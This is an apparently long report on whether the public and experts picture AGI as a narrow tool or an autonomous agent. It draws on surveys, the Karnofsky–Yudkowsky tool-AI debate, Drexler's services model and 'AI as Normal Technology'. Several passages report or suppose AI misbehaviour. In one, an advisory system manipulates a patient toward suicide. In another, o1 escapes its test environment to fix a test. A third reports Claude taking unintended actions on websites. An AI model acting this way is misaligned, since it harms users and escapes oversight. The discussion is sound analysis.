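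Asking about a specific task, without mentioning AGI, can show whether people believe in fast progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts, made that spring, of when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert said 2030, and the median superforecaster, meaning someone with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, said 2028. The public said 2037. When the survey opened, the best AI managed tasks of about an hour and a half at that success rate. Before it closed, the evaluator METR had measured just over three hours for a new Anthropic model, so 2037 looks very cautious for eight-hour tasks.

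The public, which had expected machine intelligence decades before the experts did, now expected the slowest progress of any group. It also expected AI to change society less than experts did. On a ten-level scale of such change, where credit cards are at Level 7 and electricity is at Level 8, the public's average forecast for AI in 2040 was 7.25, against 8.06 for experts. Somebody who expected an artificial person within five years would surely forecast a much larger effect than that of credit cards.

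These respondents were different from those in the earlier surveys, and probably few of them knew what eight hours of expert programming involves. The comparison still casts doubt on whether early dates for AGI reflect a firm belief in rapid progress. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, warn more generally that AI is a "varied and shifting concept" and that survey results depend heavily on how the question is framed.

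### Naming robots and planning for tools

Defenders of the tool-first view can accept that people mention film robots when someone says "AI", but they reply that people still have tools in mind when they plan. A hospital administrator might joke about the Terminator and then sign a seven-year contract for software that reads X-rays.

The word "AI" may bring robots to mind because people tend to stop calling an AI product AI once it becomes commonplace. When Zhang and Dafoe listed ten technologies that all use AI or machine learning, 64% of respondents recognised social robots as AI and 63% recognised virtual assistants, but most respondents left out Google Search and Google Translate. If familiar tools drop out of the category, robots are overrepresented in what remains. A survey that asks about "AI" could then overstate the human-like model's influence.

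The FrameWorks interviews offer some support for the second half of the reply. The interviewees worried about robots replacing people, but the remedies they proposed were training for users, responsible companies and government monitoring of bad actors, all of which would suit a dangerous power tool. But the interviewers had asked about police work, child welfare and health care, where AI in 2020 really was a specialised tool. Someone who pictured AI as the robots in films might sensibly have proposed the same remedies for those uses.

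People sometimes want policies that make no sense for a tool. In the 2024 AIMS survey, 66% of the representative sample supported a ban on developing sentient AI. The question itself mentioned sentience, so the result doesn't show that respondents would have thought of it themselves when drawing up a plan. But it suggests that the human-like model can affect what people want governments to do, at least once someone has raised it.

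## The case that the tool model is broadly right

People who picture AGI as a tool may be right, or close enough to right for planning. The best-known defenders of this view each keep one part of the tool model and give up others. Holden Karnofsky argued in 2012 that a fully general system could still have no initiative. Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that many limited services could together do everything people expect of an AGI, though he thought they might improve very quickly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued since 2025 that AI will change society slowly, even if its capabilities grow fast. A planner who expects a narrow, passive and slowly improving system can borrow something from each of these writers, but none of them would endorse the whole plan.

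### A map service for everything

In 2012 Karnofsky helped run GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and was assessing the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of AGI. The institute expected an AGI to have a utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome, and to act to get the highest score. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky complained that the institute had ignored a safer design, and gave Google Maps as an example. It compares several routes, scores each by things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. The software isn't built to make the driver take a particular route, so deceiving the driver would serve no purpose.

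Karnofsky distinguished a tool from an agent by their instructions. A tool calculates which action A would most increase some quantity P, given a fixed set of data D, and explains the result to the user, including what A would probably lead to and which other actions score well. An agent does the same calculation and then carries out A. If programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can leave the execution out.

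Almost all the software Karnofsky knew of could run as a tool. IBM's Watson had played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily list its best answers with a score for each. He concluded that a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". Using chatbots later led dvd's students to a similar view of initiative, but Karnofsky's tool could answer questions about anything.

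Karnofsky also replied to the most common objections he had heard. If a tool had to improve itself, it could do so for a set number of rounds and then stop. If it needed more data, it could recommend collecting them and explain why. The objection that people would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did, was harder to dismiss. He answered that anyone so reckless would ignore the institute's safety theories too, so the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching such agents. That may be a good answer to the institute, but in giving it he conceded that a safe design is little help if people prefer a different one.

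In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, argued that the design sounded safe mainly because Karnofsky had described it in ordinary English. Karnofsky's sketch of the code scored every possible action and reported the best one. Even Google Maps doesn't check every route, and for harder problems an exhaustive search is hopeless. Counting the moves in a Rubik's Cube solution is easy, but after the first puzzles appeared, researchers took 30 years to produce a program that solves any position in at most 20 moves. A machine that outdid people at such problems would have to invent its own methods, so its advice would depend on methods that nobody had examined.

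The user might also be unable to check the advice. Suppose the system recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. People can't confirm that the protein will fold as predicted, so they have to trust the answer. If the designers then reward the system for answers that people understand or accept, it will start to select answers for their effect on people. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system replies that death is certain and close. The patient commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. The system only displayed text, as Karnofsky wanted, but it chose the text for what the patient would do after reading it.

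Yudkowsky also disputed that most software makes suggestions. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds, all without human approval. People notice the small part of software they interact with and overlook the rest, so Google Maps is less typical than it seems.

None of this shows that a general tool is impossible, and Yudkowsky allowed that it might turn out to be the best design. He also admitted that he hadn't worked out precisely how much safety people gain by approving a machine's suggestions. That surely depends on how easily people can check the suggestion. A clinician can compare a dose with a chart in seconds and so will catch many errors, but someone reviewing a protein the system proposes will catch far fewer.

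### The pressure to remove the person

Even if a tool AI is possible and safe, its owners may prefer an agent. The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that they will, because agents are more useful and more intelligent.

The economic argument starts with speed. If a person takes up half the time a trading firm needs to make each decision, even an instantaneous algorithm can only double the firm's speed. More generally, if people take up a share *h* of the time, automating everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast, a limit engineers call Amdahl's law. As the AI improves, the person who checks it accounts for more of the remaining delay.

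The person may also eventually make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later, players let the program suggest moves and picked among them. By about 2007, according to Branwen, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mostly by preparing openings.

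Branwen argues that being able to act can make a system more intelligent, because it can choose which data to study, run experiments and learn from the results. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in records of human games, which a tool could do. It then played against itself and improved from professional to superhuman strength, partly because it could explore positions that never came up in the human games. An agent can also just give advice when acting doesn't help, so with enough training it should do at least as well as a tool.

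But agents do at least as well as tools only when judged on performance. A hospital might prefer a weaker system that waits for a person's approval. Branwen accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters could slow or even stop the adoption of agents, though "the pressure will always be there". That pressure is presumably strongest in work such as trading, where a one-second delay costs money, and weaker where customers want a person to answer for the result.

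### General ability from many limited services

Drexler (2019) questioned whether anyone needed a general agent. *Reframing Superintelligence* starts from the tasks AI products perform for people and treats each kind of task, such as translation or image recognition, as a service. As developers add more services, the collection could come to cover nearly everything people can do, including developing new services. Drexler calls this comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, his slides for a workshop in January 2019, he wrote that "comprehensive" in CAIS takes the place of "general" in AGI.

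A customer who wanted something new would describe it to a development service, which would interpret the request, ask about anything unclear, suggest designs, and build and test a product. The product wouldn't need any ability to develop AI, and its makers could test it thoroughly before release because it wouldn't change afterwards.

Drexler's main example is translation. A superb translator might draw on deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but it would still take in one text, produce another and stop. A system's knowledge can therefore be much broader than its job. This is probably the best defence of the assumption about range, because it explains how a buyer could treat a very knowledgeable system as a specialised product without misunderstanding it.

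However, Drexler's model gives the tool model no support on the pace of change. He reasons that if AI gradually automates all human tasks, it will automate the tasks that make up AI research, and each improvement will then speed up the next. This improvement would happen across the whole research process, so no single machine would have to rewrite itself, but it could still be extremely fast. The hospital planners would find this world familiar at first because each department could keep buying its own product, but their staffing plan would still fail because a supplier could produce, on request, a new service to do the work of almost any desk.

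Drexler also warned that services were not inherently safe, because they could help malicious people, make addictive products more addictive and make dangerous agents easier to build. His slides describe the model as "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive", so part of it is advice that developers can ignore. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), written by someone who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, treats the ideas as important but expresses doubt about many of the conclusions.

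Drexler has since written that he takes the importance of worries about agents for granted. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes this remark and argues that tools may well be components of a safe AGI, but that anyone who can assemble a safe agent from them can probably assemble a dangerous one by the same methods. Drexler's model describes one way to organise very capable AI, but leaves open whether everyone will organise it that way.

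### Normal in the way electricity is normal

The most influential recent defence of the tool model is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Its argument is more about society than about machines. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will spread into daily life slowly, as earlier inventions did. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and contrast this view with treating AI as "akin to a separate species".

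Narayanan's slides *AI as Normal Technology*, based on the essay, divide the route from invention to wider change into four stages. In his examples, researchers first invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies then turn it into a product, such as an editor that helps programmers write code. Early users learn what they can do with the product, perhaps by making simple apps for themselves. Finally, organisations and habits adapt, and software might become highly personal. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden advance in the laboratory needn't cause sudden change elsewhere.

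The word "normal" misled some readers. Five months later, Narayanan and Kapoor published *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which has a section headed "Normal doesn't mean mundane or predictable". They wrote that hardly anyone had foreseen how many people would treat chatbots as companions, or that flattering chatbots would contribute to what some call "AI psychosis". They would have preferred the title "AI as Technology" but feared that it wouldn't convey what they were arguing against. In a Jotwell review, a legal scholar predicts that the label will lead to "constructive misinterpretation". Readers who take the label to mean that AGI will resemble a better search engine have misread it in a way that isn't very helpful.

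The guide also separates the speed of AI progress from the speed of its effects. Interest in the essay rose after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, which Narayanan and Kapoor found strange because they expected slow effects "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". Neither a weak product nor a breakthrough would be evidence for or against their view. The tool model depends on a different claim, that the systems themselves improve slowly, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't need.

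Their evidence of slow adoption is striking, though no longer recent. Almost a year after ChatGPT began offering "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. In surveys by the American Medical Association, 11% of doctors in 2023 and 12% in 2024 reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. Organisations can ignore a better technology for a long time. Air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, despite the enormous cost of keeping it.

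Critics have replied that gradual effects don't make a technology normal. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects may arrive gradually "at first", but argues that this doesn't show AI is continuous with earlier inventions. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* argues that when machines replaced muscle power, people could turn to work that needed brains, but it is unclear what they would turn to once machines replace brains too. The post concludes that "normal" is the wrong word if Narayanan expects something very like AGI within a few decades.

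In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) reduces the dispute to whether AI could eventually do everything a person can do, and do it better. If it could, then almost by definition no jobs would be left for people. The blogger thinks developers can get there simply by paying people to record themselves doing any task that AI can't yet do, then adding the recordings to the next round of training. This is a serious reply to anyone who expects a permanent gap in AI's abilities. It is less useful for predicting when AI will take over people's work, because a hospital may be unwilling, or forbidden by law, to hand a task to a system that could do it.

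Slow adoption protects people from some effects much better than from others. The journalist Derek Thompson agreed in 2026 that AI was affecting jobs slowly, but thought its risks were abnormal enough to justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies release. Kapoor and Narayanan, in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, opposed most such restrictions and wanted governments to strengthen society's defences instead. But they conceded that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt AI. A bank that takes ten years to introduce AI agents could face hostile ones in the first year.

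They have also named a condition under which they could be wrong. In a July conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. He added that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. The 2025 guide argued that obstacles outside the technology would prevent self-improvement from leading to superintelligence, though it acknowledged in a footnote that the thesis was more likely to fail if AI achieved it.

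### The three assumptions in late 2026

Limited range is the hardest assumption to defend. Humanity's Last Exam tests expert knowledge and reasoning across many disciplines, and when Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, the best model scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The newer model could use tools, which probably explains some of the ninefold increase, but not all of it. Claude also drafts letters and writes software, and in the same month Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

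An exam covers many subjects, but answering its questions is still one kind of work. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the normal-technology essay, observes that the tasks easiest to measure tend to be the least like professional practice, which depends on context. A high exam score therefore doesn't show that a system can run a hospital ward, but it does make it unreasonable to plan as if a system built for one subject has no knowledge of others.

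Drexler's distinction between what a system knows and what its owner asks it to do still holds. If a hospital buys a general model and connects it only to the X-ray archive, then for most purposes it has an X-ray reader. The limit now comes from the hospital's contract and software settings, both of which later managers can change quickly.

AI systems became more general before they began to take more initiative. *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction?*, an earlier forum discussion, judged both sides of the 2012 debate to be fairly wrong. One participant wrote that AI had become more general than the tool camp expected but was still "extremely non-agentic", which was a fair description of the first popular chatbots. The participant was surprised, having expected general ability to require agency.

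The tool model no longer describes the leading systems. According to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), dozens of agents under one researcher took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In May, Google announced that a few dozen agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines, that Google hadn't defined what counted as human help, and that it had released neither the code nor the logs. But they accepted the demonstration as part of the "mounting evidence" that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

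The agents in both projects started work only when people gave them a task, but they then made many choices that nobody had specified. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, published online to accompany *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training for harder tasks produces this tendency whether or not developers want it. It cites OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of its test environment to repair a broken test. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use.

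Developers can still use Karnofsky's separation between proposing and acting by requiring a person's approval before an agent sends an email or changes a dose, and many buyers will want that. But requiring approval has become one setting among several, and Branwen seems to have been right that customers and companies would often choose another. *Aren't AIs just tools?* gives the same explanation, that companies make agents because their users want them. Someone who plans for an AI that only ever proposes is therefore predicting what managers will choose and how well the approval step will hold.

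The systems can no longer reasonably be described as improving slowly. The exam scores rose from 8% to 74% in less than two years, and a problem that mathematicians had been unable to solve since 1859 was solved in the same period. "AI as Normal Technology" is sometimes cited against this, but its argument is compatible with rapid improvement.

The claim that adoption will be slow has held up much better. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative but still expect the pace of adoption to depend on how fast people and organisations change. They have founded a research organisation to study, among other things, how fast AI is spreading and what slows it down. A talk to historians that month, which the newsletter How to Think About Technology (2026) published as *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, describes people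 as taking up generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable".

Evidence on adoption is older and patchier than evidence on capabilities, and access is a poor measure of adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months but apparently had only 200 million a year later, and that these totals don't show how long people use it or what they use it for. A hospital could give every employee an account in a week but take years to change how it discharges patients. Its ten-year plan might then be roughly right about the hospital itself but badly wrong about the systems used by its suppliers, competitors and would-be attackers.

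## What surveys and experiments show people assume

When Americans think of AI, a chatbot comes to mind far more often than a robot. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) asked 5,119 US adults in February which technology they thought of first. Of these, 29% named chatbots in general or a particular brand, while 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, including films like *The Terminator*. Others named AI images and videos (7%), generative AI or language models (6%) and search engines (3%).

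People seem to think of robots less often than they used to. In the British survey by Cave and colleagues, which predates ChatGPT, a quarter of the people who explained AI to an imaginary friend mentioned robots. But the two questions differ, and the American one used the word "technology", which probably led people to think of products. Chatbots were also far from everyone's first answer. The categories Pew Research Center reported add up to only 61%, so nearly four in ten people gave a rarer answer or none.

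Naming a chatbot also reveals little about what someone thinks it is, since one person uses ChatGPT as a search box and another confides in it. About half of American adults don't use chatbots, so some who named one may only have heard of it.

### Calculators, brains and assistants

The comparisons people make give a better idea of how they think AI works. For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) recruited about 1,000 Americans a month through Prolific, in 12 of the 16 months from May 2023 to August 2024. Each person completed the sentence "AI is like … because …", without being told which AI to consider. After discarding answers that ChatGPT seemed to have written, the researchers had 11,790 valid metaphors. They used software to group these by meaning, then merged the groups by hand into 20 kinds of metaphor, which covered 10,629 of the answers.

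The most common comparison was with a tool, such as a calculator or a Swiss Army knife (10%), followed by a brain (10%), a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%), a robot (8%) and a computer (7%).

Whether people mostly described an object or a person depends on how one sorts these answers. Tools, search engines, computers, libraries and mirrors are clearly objects, while assistants, children, teachers and friends are at least person-like. Brains and robots could count as either. The table adds up the published counts for each way of sorting them, with percentages of all valid answers.

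| Treatment of "brain" and "robot" | Object-like | Person-like |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 4,149 (35%) | 2,002 (17%) |
| Counted as objects | 6,222 (53%) | 2,002 (17%) |
| Counted as persons | 4,149 (35%) | 4,075 (35%) |

Comparisons with objects outnumber comparisons with persons by two to one, by three to one, or barely at all, depending on how brains and robots are classified. It is unclear from the answers which classification is right. One respondent described an external brain "you can access to help you solve problems", which sounds like a tool, while another thought of the Terminator. If the 774 comparisons with genies, gods, folklore characters and thieves count as persons, along with the brains and robots, persons outnumber objects.

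Even a perfect count would tell us little about how much range or initiative people assume AI has. A calculator and a library are both objects, though only the library covers every subject. An assistant is a person who mostly does what the boss asks. The explanation a respondent gives after "because" is sometimes more useful than the metaphor. For example, the respondent who compared AI to a scientific calculator added that it "still needs input", which is a claim about initiative. Hardly any of the 20 categories concern pace, except perhaps the child who is still learning (4%) and the force that will shape the future (5%).

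Descriptions became more human-like over the period. Cheng and colleagues measured this with a language model, which estimated whether "he" or "she" would fit a sentence better than "it". "He is a teacher" is more natural than "It is a teacher", so the teacher metaphor counts as human-like. The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34%. Comparisons with teachers, friends, assistants and robots became more common, while comparisons with computers and search engines became rarer.

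The measure is crude, because people also use "he" for dogs and gods. But the rise complicates Herd's view that the human-like model belongs mainly to people who know little about AI. Americans were hearing more about AI during those months, and they increasingly described it as a person. By a second measure, based on the meaning of the words, their metaphors became 41% warmer but implied 8% less competence. They were picturing something like a friendly assistant of middling ability, which is very different from a film robot and may be quite close to a tool.

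The data end in August 2024, before most people could have used an AI agent. People who have since watched one work unsupervised for an hour might choose a different metaphor.

### One poll question, several kinds of AI

Pollsters rarely check what people have in mind when they answer a question about AI. In a 2025 Ipsos survey, 42% of Americans said that "products and services using artificial intelligence" had more benefits than drawbacks, and 41% said the reverse. That wording can lead people to think of a tool. Pew asked about feelings instead that year, and found that 50% were concerned about AI and 10% were excited.

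For *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, the newsletter Second Raven put the Ipsos question to 500 US adults in October 2025. An AI interviewer then asked them what they had pictured. Most had thought of generative tools such as ChatGPT, but others thought of virtual assistants, search algorithms, fitness trackers or medical tools. Some had imagined a future AI unlike anything they used.

Respondents' answers differed most by whether they had considered AI's effects on society as well as on individuals. Among those who had considered only individuals, 62% said the benefits outweighed the drawbacks and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% of respondents who had also considered society, for example job losses or privacy, 31% said the benefits outweighed the drawbacks and 39% disagreed.

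Second Raven concludes that what people were thinking about entirely determined their answers. That goes too far, since nobody assigned the two ways of thinking at random, and a person who already dislikes AI may be more likely to bring up unemployment. The sample also matters, since Second Raven's overall result was 50% to 20% in favour of AI, while Ipsos had found an even split with the same question. Still, a planner who reads that half the public approves of AI should probably take this to mean that people approve of the chatbots on their phones.

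### People who don't know what AGI stands for

Many people don't know the term AGI, which is a problem for pollsters who ask about it. In *My hobby*, the blogger nablatheta describes asking 38 people at NeurIPS 2024, the biggest gathering of AI researchers, what AGI stands for. Only 63% could say. Wrong answers included "artificial generative intelligence" and "Amazon general intelligence".

The share of the general public who can say what AGI stands for is unknown. After stopping a few people in the street, nablatheta guessed that it would round down to zero, so left the question out of a later online poll. That guess looks too low now that company leaders publicly announce AGI's arrival. But if more than a third of people at a research conference couldn't say what AGI stood for, a public survey that uses the term without defining it partly measures what people guess it means.

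The online poll instead described a superhuman AI and asked whether it would ever be possible. In mid-2025, 25% of Americans thought so, and about half a year later 35% did. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 2023 AIMS survey, in which the median American expected superintelligence within five years. The difference probably comes from the wording of the questions, since opinion is unlikely to have swung that far towards doubt while AI was improving. People can more easily say no when asked whether something is possible than when asked when it will arrive, because the second question implies that it will.

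The blogger nablatheta also asked which risks from AI worried people. Losing control of AI worried 57%, and job losses and lower wages worried 56%. If the samples are comparable, at least a fifth of Americans worry about losing control of AI while doubting that a superhuman one is possible. They may be picturing something less capable than a person but hard to stop, or they may have just ticked a worrying item on a list. Because nablatheta doesn't name the polling company, readers can't check how it chose its respondents.

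### What Germans expected within ten years

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2026), in *Charting the AI perception gap*, asked more specific questions about the future. They compared about 1,100 members of the German public with 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany. Each participant rated 15 statements, drawn at random from 71, about what AI would be like in ten years. The scale had six points, from "will not happen" to "will happen", which the researchers converted to a range from −100 to +100. Their preprint, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), lists the average expectation for each statement, including these:

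| In ten years, AI … | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| can no longer be controlled by humans | +18 | −24 |
| is more intelligent than humans | +18 | −6 |
| has its own consciousness | −11 | −52 |
| considers humans a threat | −12 | −47 |
| destroys humanity | −20 | −76 |
| can optimise itself | +45 | +58 |

The public leaned towards expecting an AI that is more intelligent than people and that nobody can control. dvd's students believed nearly the opposite about control. The public also leaned against expecting the AI to be conscious or hostile, so what most people described was closer to an industrial accident than to a robot rebellion in a film.

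Experts, by contrast, expected AI to stay under control, although they were more confident than the public that it could optimise itself. This broadly fits Herd's division between specialists and the public.

Some of the gap arises because the public gave fairly middling ratings to almost every statement, so its average was bound to be higher than the experts' when they firmly ruled something out. This can't be the whole explanation for the statement about control, because the public's rating of +18 was above its average of +13 for all 71 statements. The experts' averages are also rough, because each expert rated only 15 statements, so only about 25 experts would have rated any one of them.

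Petrova (2026), in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, reports that the researchers collected these answers in early 2023, soon after ChatGPT became famous. In an exploratory analysis that Petrova also describes, the statements fell into two groups according to how people rated them. One group described supportive systems such as health monitors, which both the public and the experts generally liked. The other described autonomous, dominant systems that make political decisions or determine warfare. People may therefore think of AI both as a tool and as something that rules over them, much as the FrameWorks interviewees held conflicting models, and a survey statement can bring out either view.

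### What one answer says about the next

All these surveys asked for opinions about AI, and the wording often suggested the answer. An experiment can test the assumption about range more directly by showing people how a system performed on one task and asking how well they expect it to do on another. Someone who thinks of the system as a set of separate narrow tools should not use the first result to predict the second, just as they would not judge a chess program's ability in French by whether it wins at chess.

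Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, ran such an experiment on a large scale. A participant first estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. The participant then saw the model's answer to a different question and could revise the estimate. The researchers call the rule that connects the two the "human generalization function". If *b*(*x*) is the first estimate for question *x*, and *b*(*x* | *x*′) is the estimate after seeing the answer to question *x*′, the quantity of interest is

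Δ = *b*(*x* | *x*′) − *b*(*x*).

If people saw each ability as a separate tool, Δ would be zero whenever the two questions came from different fields.

The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests for language models, covering subjects such as mathematics, law and literature, as well as reasoning puzzles. In a pilot study with random pairs of questions, Δ was usually zero, so the researchers call the function "sparse". To find the exceptions, they trained a small language model to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and then used more pairs of that kind. Most of the 18,972 examples were therefore selected because they were likely to change people's minds, so the collection can't show how often people generalise in everyday life.

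People's changes to their estimates followed a pattern. Given one pair of questions that had changed beliefs and one that hadn't, the best prediction model correctly distinguished them about 81% of the time. For instance, a wrong answer in chemistry was very likely to change what people expected on a question about metabolism, while a right answer about a television sitcom was unlikely to affect what they expected in arithmetic. The model also predicted a 46% chance that people would change their estimate after a wrong answer, compared with 32% after a right one.

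People seem to group an AI's abilities roughly by school subject, which is broader than a single narrow tool but narrower than full generality. The many unrevised estimates are ambiguous, though, because participants may have thought the two subjects were unrelated, or may have expected the model to be good at both all along.

These inferences can mislead people even when the AI gets better. Vafa and colleagues give the example of two models that both do arithmetic perfectly. The first can do nothing else, and its users soon notice. The second can also do advanced calculus but fails at elementary calculus. Its users conclude that it is good at mathematics, give it all their calculus problems and end up with more mistakes. Of the eight real models from that period that the researchers compared, the largest, GPT-4, matched people's expectations best if users accepted a 50% chance of a right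 answer, but worst, by a small margin, if they demanded 99%.

### Grammar, travel and pictures

People also carry expectations between tasks that have almost nothing in common. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 Americans used a simulated AI assistant to spot grammatical errors, plan a day's travel and answer questions about pictures. The researchers scripted it to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures, and varied the order of the tasks. In each round, participants either answered for themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

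If a participant's estimate was ten points higher at the end of one task, their first estimate for the next task was typically three to four points higher, depending on the statistical method. A person who saw the assistant as three separate products sharing one interface would not have carried their estimate over from one task to the next.

Some of this could be temperament, since people who generally trust machines rate them highly on every task. But the AI's actual accuracy in the previous task also predicted the next estimate when the researchers left participants' own ratings out of the analysis. The researchers had set that accuracy themselves, so temperament can hardly explain the link. The AI's performance in one task affected what participants expected in the next.

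Biswas and colleagues infer that users form a single overall impression of a multipurpose AI. They treat any carry-over between tasks as a departure from rationality, which seems too strict, because when one system does all three jobs, success at one is some evidence that its developers did good work. The overall impression was also fairly weak, since six or seven of every ten points disappeared when the task changed.

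The estimates also affected behaviour. People who expected the AI to be right were considerably more likely to let it answer, while those confident in their own ability were less likely to. A clinician impressed by a system's discharge letters might therefore check its X-ray reports a little less carefully, whatever its record with X-rays.

### Expecting AI to find the same things hard

People seem to judge an AI's general ability by the standards they would apply to a person. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this "human projection". They took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the average person. But ChatGPT did no worse on the problems that people found hard than on the rest.

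In one experiment, some participants predicted how a randomly chosen person would do on a set of problems and others predicted how ChatGPT would do, all with money at stake. Their expectations fell as the problems got harder for people, about half as steeply for ChatGPT as for a person. They lowered their estimates more after a failure on an easy problem than on a hard one, and raised them more after a success on a hard problem than on an easy one. This is a sensible way to judge a student, but it suits ChatGPT less well because its results didn't follow the same order of difficulty.

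In a second experiment, participants decided 60 times whether to give a problem to a human or an AI, and saw after each decision whether their choice had succeeded. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. The best policy was therefore to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants ended up giving it both kinds, which is the mistake one would expect from people who think a system better than them at hard mathematics must also be better at easy mathematics. When the researchers presented the AI as a neutral "black box", only 15% did so.

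These participants treated the AI as less specialised than it was. Someone who thought of AI strictly as a tool could easily have believed that a machine is better at some problems and worse at others, since most tools are like that.

The third test used Dewey, a chatbot that gives parents advice. About 900 current or expecting parents saw real examples of Dewey misunderstanding a question. Some saw a mistake that a person might have made, comparable to explaining where in the car to install a car seat when asked which brand to buy. Others saw an answer that was just as useless but stranger, comparable to answering the same question with a brand of baby food. Of those who saw the stranger mistakes, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the more natural ones. Most of Dewey's answers were in fact very useful, so people were judging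 the whole system by how odd its mistakes seemed.

### What the experiments leave untested

These results make it unlikely that people assume an AI has a strictly narrow range of abilities. When an AI succeeded or failed at one task, participants changed what they expected of it at another, even when the tasks were as different as grammar and travel. They also gave an AI tasks that people did better, because it had done well at other tasks.

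People may still make a looser assumption about an AI's range, expecting it to be good at a family of related subjects and being surprised when it can do something quite different. Participants knew the system would attempt each task in front of them, so the experiments don't show how many kinds of task people would think of unprompted. The hospital planners who imagined one program for X-rays and another for drug doses had to think of the tasks themselves.

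None of the experiments tests whether people expect an AI to take a step that nobody asked for. The AI answered the questions researchers gave it, and the participants in Biswas and colleagues' study decided each time whether to let it. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) comes a little closer, although its AI also only chose between options it was given. Participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf in economic problems that involved risk, patience or generosity. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Individuals also tended to predict the choice they had made themselves, and those with more experience of AI predicted no more accurately. People who delegate such decisions may therefore supervise an AI too little because they expect it to share their preferences.

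The experiments also don't show whether people anticipate the pace of AI progress, because every system in them had a fixed level of ability. Participants in the grammar and travel experiment revised their estimates only about half as much as the rules of probability implied. This doesn't show that people will also fall behind when AI improves, because noticing that a system is better than you thought is different from expecting next year's version to be better still. Dreyfuss and Raux modelled the effects of human projection as a technology improves, but they didn't test the model's predictions on people. In the model, people adopt AI too late and then use it for too much, including tasks that humans still do better.

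Above all, none of these studies described an AGI to people and asked what work it could do, what it would do without instructions, or how different it would be a year later. The poll about superhuman AI asked only whether such a system was possible and whether building it was a good idea. None of them asked the same people about both a chatbot and an AGI. Someone who answered "ChatGPT" in the February survey might imagine AGI as a better ChatGPT or as a robot with plans of its own, or might not recognise the term.

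## Why a general system might be mistaken for a narrow one

Psychologists were studying how people misjudge tools, growth and other minds long before chatbots were sold. Some of their findings could explain why people treat a general system as a specialised tool, but most bear on only one or two of the tool model's assumptions, and researchers have tested few of them on AI. There are also simpler explanations. For example, a student who only has a free chatbot, hears from her teachers that it is unreliable and ignores advertising could arrive at the tool model without reasoning incorrectly.

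### A box full of tacks

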